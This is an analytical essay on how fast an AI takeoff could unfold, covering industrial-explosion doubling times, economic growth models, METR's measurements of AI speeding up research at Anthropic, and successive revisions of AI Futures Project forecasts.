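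Dario Amodei forecasts that biology will make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, about ten times the usual pace. He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. A few people make many of these discoveries, which suggests that skill is scarce. Some discoveries also came late. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor. That example is persuasive partly because of hindsight, since nobody knows how many other curiosities would have proved as useful if they had received the same attention.

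Amodei is open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one. Although both could mean a hundredfold speed-up, he treats them differently because experiments take a minimum amount of time and some have to follow others, so a chain of them can fit into ten years but not into one. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a figure of a century of technological progress in a decade, once AI can replace human researchers.

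The *AI 2027* takeoff forecast predicts that superintelligence will do AI research 2,000 times as fast as people would. If it does laboratory science only ten times as fast, work that would take people 50 years will take five. That is about six times as long as the forecast's estimate for getting from a superhuman coder to superintelligence.

### A drug from idea to patient

Better thinking would shorten some stages of drug development much more than others.

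| Stage | What sets the pace | What better thinking can do |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a molecule | Thought and computing | Shorten nearly all of it |
| Tests on cells | Days or weeks of growth and chemical reactions | Reduce the number of rounds and run many at once |
| Tests on animals | Months or more of animal biology | Replace some tests with better cell models or simulations |
| Trials in people | Often years, while the disease runs its course | Find drugs with larger effects, which need fewer patients |
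| Approval | Law and regulators' workload | Supply clearer evidence |
| Manufacture and delivery | Plants, supplies and staff | Make better use of existing plants |

Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. More effective drugs do need fewer trial patients. In the earlier example, testing a treatment that cuts yearly deaths from 10% to 8% took about 3,200 patients in each group. By the same formula, testing one that cuts them from 10% to 2% would take only about 135 in each group. Recruitment would be far quicker, although doctors would still have to wait a year to count the deaths.

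Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. He allows about a year for a drug that works very well, and he expects a few attempts. Three attempts in a row would take three years, but testing a thousand candidates side by side makes it likelier that one succeeds in the first round. Drugs against ageing would take much longer, because ageing itself takes decades.

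Physical delays slow some things more than others. Chan and colleagues point out that viruses copy and spread themselves, whereas people have to make vaccines, distribute them and give them to one person at a time. An AI that speeds up the design of both could therefore do harm well before it transforms industry or medicine.

### How fast machines could make more machines

Forethought uses "industrial explosion" for a feedback loop in which robots and factories build more robots and factories. In its podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss three phases. AI first directs human workers, then machines build more machines without people, and finally factories assemble products atom by atom.

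*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a simple estimate of how fast robots could multiply. It puts a robot's annual return at 200% of its price, after subtracting $25,000 a year for electricity, computing, maintenance and wear. If owners spent all of that return on more robots, the number of robots would double in about four months. Outside investment could speed this up, but the estimate assumes that building robot factories causes no delay.

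Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, is even more optimistic about robots. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks, if the factory it works in already exists. Yet the economy he describes takes about a year to double, because the factories have to double too.

Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, calculated this from US government records of what about 400 industries bought from one another in 2017, such as how much steel goes into machinery and how much machinery a steel mill needs. Binder used the mathematician John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests everything. The calculation assumes that AI and robots do all the work but technology otherwise stays the same.

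*The AI Industrial Explosion*, his longer series, starts with a doubling time of about 10 months if labour is free and plants run day and night. Adding the cost of robots and computing, higher mining and energy costs, and construction delays raises it to 14 months. If people also consume part of the output, the doubling time is about 26 months. Robots make up only 1.4% of output in the fastest-growing economy, while machinery's share rises from 1% to 17%.

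Construction delays matter more as growth gets faster. In a simplified version of Binder's model, capital would grow at a rate *a* if it became useful at once. If it takes a time τ to become useful, the growth rate λ satisfies

$$\lambda = a\,e^{-\lambda\tau}$$

If the economy doubles every two months and a factory takes six months to become useful, the economy will be eight times as large by then as it was when the factory was funded. To sustain that pace, capital has to be eight times as productive as it would need to be without the delay, compared with 1.4 times for a delay of one month.

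Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Binder thinks robot crews could finish in three to six months. The average delay between spending and completion would be about half that, since builders do not buy everything on the first day. His faster scenarios remove all the time spent on permits, but concrete still has to harden, and chip plants still need time to reduce the share of faulty chips.

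### Ten doublings

Ten doublings multiply physical capacity by 1,024. This takes ten years if capacity doubles every year, or 20 months if it doubles every two months. The table gives the assumptions behind several doubling rates, mostly Binder's.

| Doubling time | Ten doublings | How machines reproduce | Materials and energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 months | 22 years | Robots use 2017 methods, and people consume part of the output | Mining and energy cost more than today |
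| 1 year | 10 years | Robots use 2017 methods, plants run almost nonstop and owners reinvest everything | Mining and energy cost more than today |
| 4 to 8 months | 3.3 to 6.7 years | Firms redesign production for robots, using methods that already exist | No new allowance for depletion |
| 2 months | 1.7 years | Robots, chips and machine tools need technology beyond existing methods | Power systems repay the energy used to build them within weeks |
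| 16 days | 5 months | Only the power system and the factories behind it count | Light solar panels last one year, with storage and a 1,000 km grid |

Some of the gain in the third row comes from old methods. According to the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery would suit a robot economy better than a 2017 mill with five workers and a lot of machinery, because labour would be cheap and a shortage of capital would limit growth.

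The last row is the limit that energy sets on growth. An economy powered by solar panels cannot double faster than the panels can produce the energy needed to make more panels. Today's panels take about a year to do this, partly because manufacturers build them to last 25 years. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder designs a system that lasts one year and produces the energy used to make it in about ten days. Including the factories and their construction delays, the system could double in 16 days. The design depends on solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale. Binder adds that robots and chips might well grow more slowly than energy because their supply chains are longer.

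Forethought has used living things as a guide to what might eventually be possible. If robots could reproduce as fast as fruit flies, industry might double about as quickly. A commenter on Forethought's essay *The Industrial Explosion* objects to treating such comparisons as a limit on machines, because engineers, unlike evolution, can accept a loss now to build infrastructure that is useful later. But fruit flies have an advantage over factories, since they eat sugars and proteins that other organisms have already made. The fastest algae make their own using sunlight and double every couple of hours, though Binder notes that they cannot generate electricity or form large, stable structures.

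A thousandfold increase might also exceed the available energy and materials. Binder's tables put world power use at 18 terawatts and the output of solar panels covering all land at 6,000 terawatts, about 330 times as much. If energy use grew in step with production, it would pass that limit during the ninth doubling. Further growth would require more output from the same energy, or power from nuclear plants, the oceans or space. Some materials would run short earlier. Oil would largely run out while the economy was growing fourfold, and the solar design would use up known tin reserves at roughly 27 times today's power use. Engineers can replace many scarce materials, so these shortages are more likely to slow growth than to stop it at once.

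### The first two doublings

The calculated rates apply to an economy that already consists mostly of automated factories and the industries that supply them. In Binder's model of the transition from today's economy, which makes many consumer goods and few robots, electricity generation took about four years to double and another two to double again.

If the first two doublings of electricity took four years and two years, and the next eight took one year each, a thousandfold increase would take 14 years. If those last eight took only two months each, it would take 7.3 years, with six of those years spent on the first two doublings. Two forecasters could therefore agree that machines will eventually double every two months but publish dates several years apart because they disagree about how soon existing industry can build the first automated factories.

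Existing factories are also the best reason to expect a quicker start. Binder's model uses the production methods of 2017, but a superintelligence could direct human workers, use idle plants and redesign products to suit the machines already available. According to Binder, more people might work in factories during the boom.

Chips are a likely source of delay. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argues that chips could become the main bottleneck, perhaps by the fourth doubling, because advanced chip plants are so complex and slow to build. Binder replies that chips are a small share of all the capital needed, so the economy can build extra capacity early. He concedes that he hasn't looked at chips in detail, and his answer assumes that AI needs about as much computing power as a human brain. If it needed a thousand times as much, he accepts that growth could be considerably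 slower for a while.

A commenter on a Forethought podcast episode with Binder argues that his work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is. The criticism is fair, because Binder calculates how fast machines could reproduce, and most of the doubt is about how soon people will build the first ones and what they will do with the output.

### When some tasks still need people

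Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that fully automating production would speed up growth dramatically even without automating research, because machines could then make more machines. But full automation is a demanding assumption. Economists call the tasks that machines cannot do "weak links" because they can hold back everything else, no matter how cheap it becomes.

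Weak links are part of Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model in which spending on AI automates more tasks, which raises output and pays for more AI. A number called ρ sets how strongly the remaining tasks hold back the rest. If AI supplies practically unlimited labour for a share *x* of tasks and people move to the other tasks, the economy's effective labour can grow by at most a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-x}\right)^{1 - 1/\rho}$$

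With the model's standard value of −0.65, the exponent is 2.54, not far from the 3 in Davidson's upper limit for research. If people cannot change jobs, the exponent falls to 1.54.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Highest gain in labour if people change jobs | Highest gain if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 50% | 5.8-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 90% | 350-fold | 35-fold |

Even partial automation can have large effects on economic growth. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth in the GATE model can exceed 20% a year when AI does 30% of tasks, compared with about 3% for the world economy in recent decades. When they added underinvestment in research, uncertain investors and workers who cannot change jobs to the model, growth was still 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated.

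These results are weak evidence about how long the physical work would take. The technical paper on *GATE* acknowledges that the model does not distinguish manual tasks from cognitive ones, and Epoch AI says the model assumes AI can replace people in every task without extra equipment such as robots. Potlogea and Ho themselves reject the model's standard forecast of 23% growth in 2027 as far too aggressive. The model also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, many times what anyone planned to spend, and the economists who built it cannot fully explain the discrepancy.

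Other economists expect far less growth. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists Epoch AI's 30% growth forecast beside forecasts of 0.25% to 0.6% from economists at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Much of the gap comes from different expectations about how much work AI will take over. Binder thinks that anyone who forecasts slow growth is in effect predicting that full automation will not happen.

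His own answer is that weak links disappear as the economy grows. If people still have to do one task in twenty, workers from the other nineteen can move to it, and production can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. By then, he expects machines to do the last task too. But by the same reasoning, a thousandfold increase requires automating nearly all of the remaining tasks, until people do only one in a thousand.

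### Research or ordinary work

Amodei expects the largest early gains to come from research, but Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that ordinary work will matter more. US output per hour worked grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022, and research and development accounted for only about 0.4 percentage points of that. More and better equipment accounted for about half of the growth, and better management and learning on the job also contributed. American employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour.

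These figures come from an economy in which people did nearly all the work. They do not show what a thousandfold increase in research would achieve. Companies would also have bought much less new equipment if nobody had invented it.

The essay's stronger point is that much of medical research requires more than abstract reasoning. It lists 14 tasks of medical scientists and classifies only 6 as requiring abstract reasoning alone, including just one of the five most important. The other four involve work such as handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and planning studies with other people. The list supports Erdil and Barnett's view that AI will automate much ordinary work before it automates research, but mainly for fields such as medicine, because nearly all AI research happens on computers.

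### How long people take to change

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, because organisations and laws change slowly even when a technology works. Factories, for instance, gained little from electric motors until their owners rearranged the buildings and the work to suit the motors.

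Binder accepts that adoption takes time but thinks this can only delay an industrial explosion. Adopting AI workers would be more like hiring skilled employees than installing a new kind of machine, and businesses and the public have taken up generative AI faster than they took up personal computers or the internet. If one state banned robots, the factories could move to a neighboring state, and a country that refused robots would fall behind one that used them.

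He also calls a few years of delay a rounding error, since nobody knows whether AI that can do human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable when estimating the date of the industrial explosion, but a few years matter more when estimating how long the economy will take to transform once that AI exists, because three extra years could turn a seven-year wait into ten.

Competition is a good reason to expect somebody to build the factories, but a weaker reason to expect fast construction everywhere. Permits, safety rules and public opposition differ between industries and countries, so a company that can build a robot factory in one country may still have to wait years to open a mine in another.

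### Ten probabilities multiplied together

In an earlier forecast, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) tried to include the physical and political steps as well as the software. They put the chance that AI would do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043 below 1%. The judges of the contest they entered had put it between about 10% and 45%. Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI.

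They gave each of ten conditions a probability, assuming that the earlier ones had come true:

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers find the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Running AI costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Chip and power production grow enough | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
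| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

Multiplying the ten probabilities gives 0.4%. They average about 58%, so the product can be this low without any single condition looking hopeless. For the product to reach 10%, the average would have to be about 79%.

This method's strength is that nobody can leave out the factories by accident. Anyone who thinks the final probability is too low has to say which condition should have a higher one, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invited readers to enter their own estimates.

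The weakness is that people find it hard to judge each step as if all the earlier ones had succeeded. Suppose progress is equally likely to be easy, with each of ten steps having a 90% chance of success, or hard, with each having a 30% chance. Taken separately, each step has a 60% chance, and multiplying ten of those gives 0.6%. The true chance that all ten succeed is 17%, because a few early successes are evidence that progress is easy, which makes the later steps more likely to succeed.

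Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew of this danger. They raised some estimates to allow for earlier successes, for example by assuming that a world close to such AI would build chip plants and power stations much faster than today. They also thought success made some steps less likely, since powerful AI could provoke regulation or war.

The lowest number in the table depends heavily on how much computing a human brain does. That number is based on an estimate of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, whereas Binder uses an estimate of 10¹⁵ by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith. By Carlsmith's estimate, a server that costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre, matches 30 brains. At 10²⁰, matching one brain takes more than 3,000 such servers, which would cost about $1.4 billion. Yet raising this condition's probability from 16% to 90% would lift the final answer only to 2.2%, because it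 is still multiplied by the other nine probabilities.

A probability of success by 2043 also doesn't measure how long the wait would be. If cheap robots arrived in 2044, that would count as a failure, even though they were only a year late. Many of the steps can also happen in parallel. If robots took six years to develop and power plants took eight, both could be ready in eight years instead of fourteen if people started building the power plants without waiting for the robots.

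## What measured speed-ups and revised forecasts show

The takeoff forecasts start with a stage in which AI speeds up research that people still direct. That stage is under way, so forecasters can now compare part of their estimates with measurements.

### Speed-ups measured one developer at a time

The most direct way to measure a speed-up is by experiment. METR randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without AI by experienced open-source programmers. With the AI of early 2025, tasks took 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39%). In February 2026, METR (2026) reported a follow-up with newer AI, in which programmers from the original study took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less. Those are speed-ups of 1.22 and 1.04, but both confidence intervals include no effect.

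METR thinks the true speed-up was larger. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that some programmers refused to take part, or held back certain tasks, because they expected AI to help so much. Others ran several AI agents at once, so the time they spent on one task no longer reflected how much they got done. The method stopped working just as AI became useful enough to make the result interesting, and METR now considers it unreliable.

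Anthropic instead asks its own staff how much AI speeds up their work. According to Lifland and colleagues, the coding speed-up that employees reported rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October 2026, users of the company's best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be unaided, twice the figure from a few months before.

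According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR regards these polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and for the coarseness and framing of its questions.

Anthropic estimates that the share of research led by AI rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, based on ratings by its own models. Even if the ratings are right, the share doesn't measure how fast the research goes. AI may now be leading some research that nobody would have bothered with before.

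### Twice as fast, by one index

METR's autumn assessment tried to measure the speed-up across Anthropic as a whole. METR staff worked inside the company from August 12 to October 29, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most of the evidence they could publish comes from an index that combines the scores of Anthropic's models on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimates a speed-up factor of about 2, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

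The result depends on how METR draws the line. Other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than theirs. Rodriguez reports that Ord also gets about 1.4 by treating Anthropic's Mythos model as a one-off jump caused by a much bigger training run. Another AI safety researcher, Buck Shlegeris, replied that the index was never METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part Anthropic did not redact. He may be right, but outsiders can't check. METR wrote about 100 pages and says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

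AI progress had also sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability and traced it to reasoning models. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considered four explanations for the jump in Anthropic's results in the spring, including a new model perhaps five times as large as the last and AI that made researchers far more productive. Todd did not consider the productivity explanation among the most plausible but could not rule it out. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed to faster progress in late 2025, and that progress before then may have been unusually slow.

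METR attributes perhaps 80% of today's acceleration to AI. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of $2^{0.8} \approx 1.7$, the figure the AI Futures Project uses. If Tadepalli is right that AI's share is below half, AI contributes a factor of less than about 1.4.

A 1.7-fold speed-up in AI progress implies a much larger increase in research labour. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute roughly half of AI progress to software. If AI has not sped up the other half, software has to advance 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, this takes about five times as much research labour. By the same arithmetic, the twelvefold productivity in the staff poll would make overall progress about 2.5 times as fast. The poll and index results therefore differ less than they appear to.

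Anthropic had set a warning threshold of two years of progress in one year. In August it said publicly that its speed-up was below that, but according to Rodriguez, METR put Anthropic's private figure at 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic has since said that it has crossed it, but the margin of error runs from 1.3 to 3, so the exact date is unknown.

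### What the index leaves out

The index covers tasks with clear right answers, while the next stage of the forecasts depends on research taste. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also tested some tasks that require judgement. They asked models to design new evaluations of AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

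Figures from inside OpenAI show a similar gap. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The best public models succeed half the time on METR tasks that have checkable answers and would take a person up to 27 hours. OpenAI's agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

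Naam concludes from such data, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that forecasts based on benchmarks badly overestimate what AI can do at work, and that the error is growing. The first claim is well supported, but the second is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's own trend. In October its agents completed 35% of tasks lasting four to eight hours, compared with 23% of tasks half as long in March. So the length of task they can handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. That is considerable growth, though slower than METR's recent doubling time of under four months.

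### Four revisions in a year

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast four times between December 2025 and November 2026. The first three rows of the table give median dates for an Automated Coder, and the last row gives the later milestone that the group emphasised in November.

| Revision | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 | A new model in which early AI helps research less |
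| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | Faster progress in coding |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New ways of estimating the date |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | METR's estimate for Anthropic |

The December revision mostly corrected the group's own method. With its central settings, the *AI 2027* timelines model had put the arrival of a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new model put it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those five years to expecting less help from AI before it automates all coding, partly because the old model ignored diminishing returns. It attributes one year each to slower growth in chips and staff, counting the chips needed for experiments, and new settings for the benchmark trend.

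In April, by contrast, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened its estimates of how long METR's time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, this lower requirement alone brings the Automated Coder's arrival forward by about six months.

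August brought small changes in the dates but a useful new method. Suppose AI makes programmers *u* times as fast, and the extra part, *u* − 1, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central estimates were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a speed-up of 20 for an Automated Coder. The extra part then has to grow from 1 to 19:

$$5 \times \log_2 \frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

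which gives May 2028. The next table changes only the present speed-up and the doubling time. The speed-ups of 1.04 and 1.2 are close to METR's experimental results, and 4 is what Anthropic's staff reported in April.

| Speed-up in coding today | Months to an Automated Coder, doubling in 5 months | Months, doubling in 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 44 | 31 |
| 1.2 | 33 | 23 |
| 2 | 21 | 15 |
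| 4 | 13 | 9 |

The lowest experimental figure implies a wait more than three times as long as the employees' estimates do. If employees exaggerate by a constant factor, the starting point is wrong but the doubling time is still right, whereas if they exaggerate more with each new model, the doubling time is wrong too.

### November 2026

METR's report changed the picture within days. The most aggressive version of the group's August model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by 1.7 or more by November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, then estimated the date of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways, using METR's findings and other company data:

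| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only runs of the full model that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point of ability on a benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI automates | late 2027 |
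| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |

All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028.

The earliest date comes from the least trustworthy method. When something happens that was very unlikely under a model, the runs that still fit are mostly extreme ones, in which several quantities are high at once. Those runs are informative if the model is sound and the real world is such an extreme case, but if the model has the wrong structure, they have only been selected for matching one number. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had failed and reached no strong conclusion.

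Ryan Greenblatt also revised his forecast. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong and that the report makes him think superintelligence within one to two years is much more likely. In a later post, Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought many people were only then accepting what the companies had been saying for months, and that some were overreacting.

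Paul Christiano, who argued for a gradual takeoff in 2018 and now sits on OpenAI's board, went further. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that, speaking for himself, he saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. He wants companies to pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. Most people who worry about such disasters expect a few more years before one happens. Christiano's warning doesn't obviously contradict his older view, because a takeoff that starts gradually can still finish fast. He had argued that mediocre AI would speed up research before excellent AI existed, and a measured twofold speed-up before full automation roughly fits that.

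### The start date and the length of the takeoff

These revisions mainly changed when takeoff was forecast to start. In April, the median forecasts for an Automated Coder and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI both moved about a year and a half earlier, so the gap between them hardly changed. In August, the group's decision to simulate training runs made the forecast takeoff somewhat slower, while its start moved slightly earlier.

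December was the exception, because the start moved later and the median takeoff also got longer, though for a separate reason, the new estimate of how fast research taste improves. Even so, the new model assigned a 38% probability to a takeoff at least as fast as the median in *AI 2027*.

The November forecast implies a short takeoff, since it puts a superhuman AI researcher and quite possibly a Top-Expert-Dominating AI in the same year. METR's measurements cover only the stage in which AI assists people, so the short takeoff comes from the models and the forecasters' judgement. In the group's model, takeoff tends to be faster when it starts earlier. Kokotajlo had doubts about this in December, because a later start would let companies accumulate enormous numbers of chips, which could make the takeoff extremely fast.

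The group's grading of *AI 2027* is also evidence about when the takeoff will start. In April the group judged that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August at 70% to 90%. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace it would arrive in about March 2028, and at 70% to 90%, between May 2027 and January 2028.

Three months later, Lifland and colleagues judged that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The two results are compatible because the grading covered more of the scenario's predictions, whereas the November comparison used a single quantity. Lifland told AXRP that in *AI 2027*, AI was already making software progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026. None of this tests the scenario's prediction that going from superhuman coder to superintelligence takes a year, because that period has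 not begun.

### Whether forecasters leave too much out

People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler and colleagues asked students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days, or 49 days if everything went as badly as it could, but they took 55.

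If Kokotajlo and Lifland had underestimated every stage of the work by the same proportion, their takeoff would last about 16 months instead of ten. That difference matters, but the takeoff would still be fast. The experiment may not apply to their forecast, because Buehler and colleagues found that people underestimate how long they will take to finish their own tasks, but not how long other people will take. It is a better reason to doubt AI company employees' forecasts of their own progress, and some of these employees expect automated research even sooner than the AI Futures Project does.

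Forgotten steps are a more serious concern. The group first left out several things, including diminishing returns, chips for experiments and training time, and each omission made its forecasts too early. A list of known steps also tends to be too short, because unexpected obstacles are much more common than expected obstacles that never appear.

Critics of the timelines model found a deeper fault in one of its two curves. In 2025 its makers gave about 40% of their probability to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all of them together take

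$$4.5\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = \frac{4.5}{1 - 0.9} = 45 \text{ months}$$

The curve reaches infinity after 45 months wherever it begins. It takes 37 months to go from a horizon of 15 minutes to one of ten working years, the level at which Lifland expected a superhuman coder, and 45 months to get there from 15 nanoseconds. Starting with a horizon sixty billion times shorter therefore delays the superhuman coder by only eight months. The forecast depended almost entirely on the 10% reduction in each successive doubling time, yet the original model included no uncertainty about that figure. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and later gave it a range.

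The first model was biased towards early dates, as its makers have largely conceded, but their corrected forecast was then too late about the speed-up in November 2026. Davidson's model originally put human-level AI around 2040. The AI Futures Project says that with newer data it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, because chips and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected. Other forecasts have been too early, such as Moravec's 1988 prediction of human-level AI by 2010. The record since 2020 suggests that forecasts have more often been too late, but it covers only predictions about the first stage. No takeoff has been completed, so estimates of its length can't yet be checked.

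### Why Lifland adjusts in both directions

Lifland treats his model's two outputs differently. In December he set his median for the start about a year and a half later than the model's, to allow for undiscovered mistakes and data shortages. He had made a similar adjustment in April 2025, choosing 2030 when the model gave late 2028. By December he was glad he had, but after November that adjustment looks much less wise.

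For the takeoff, he raised the estimated chance of reaching superintelligence within a year of an Automated Coder from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. He agrees that unknown mistakes would, on balance, make a takeoff slower as well. But he thinks the model leaves out factors that would make a takeoff faster, and that these matter more. It omits AI that designs and builds hardware, the automation of the wider economy, and the possibility that a company with vast amounts of AI labour would switch to research that needs fewer chips.

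None of these helps much until AI can do the work, so they shorten the takeoff but cannot make it start much sooner. Hardware takes time to build, which is why Lifland's adjustment is small for takeoffs of under a year and large for those of under three. His reasoning is consistent, but the size of each adjustment is a judgement, and a forecaster who expected factories and permits to be slow could reasonably make the three-year adjustment much smaller.

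### Several curves through the same measurement

Mowshowitz warns that when growth is exponential, small changes in how fast things accelerate can greatly change when they happen. METR's estimate allows a wide range of such changes. In one calculation, Lifland and colleagues used speed-ups in AI progress of 1.2 times in May 2026 and 1.7 times in November. The table shows five curves that pass exactly through both points.

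| How the speed-up grows | May 2027 | November 2027 | Time from November 2026 to a tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rise was a single jump | 1.7 | 1.7 | never |
| It gains 0.5 every six months | 2.2 | 2.7 | 8.3 years |
| It is multiplied by 1.42 every six months | 2.4 | 3.4 | 2.5 years |
| The part above 1 grows 3.5-fold every six months | 3.5 | 9.6 | 1 year |
| The part above 1 follows a curve that becomes infinite in 2.4 months | no limit | no limit | 2.2 months |

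A takeoff cannot follow the last curve all the way, because training a new AI takes time, but the early part of a very fast one could resemble it. The other four curves describe patterns companies have seen before, such as a one-off gain from a new method or steady exponential growth.

Another six months of data would rule out the fastest curve and might rule out the second fastest, but it would not separate the three slowest. Those three predict speed-ups of 1.7, 2.2 and 2.4 for May 2027, all within METR's present margin of error of 1.3 to 3.

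The May 2026 estimate is as uncertain as the November one. If AI was already making progress 1.4 times as fast in May, rather than 1.2, the fourth curve takes 27 months instead of 12 to reach a tenfold pace, even with the same November figure.
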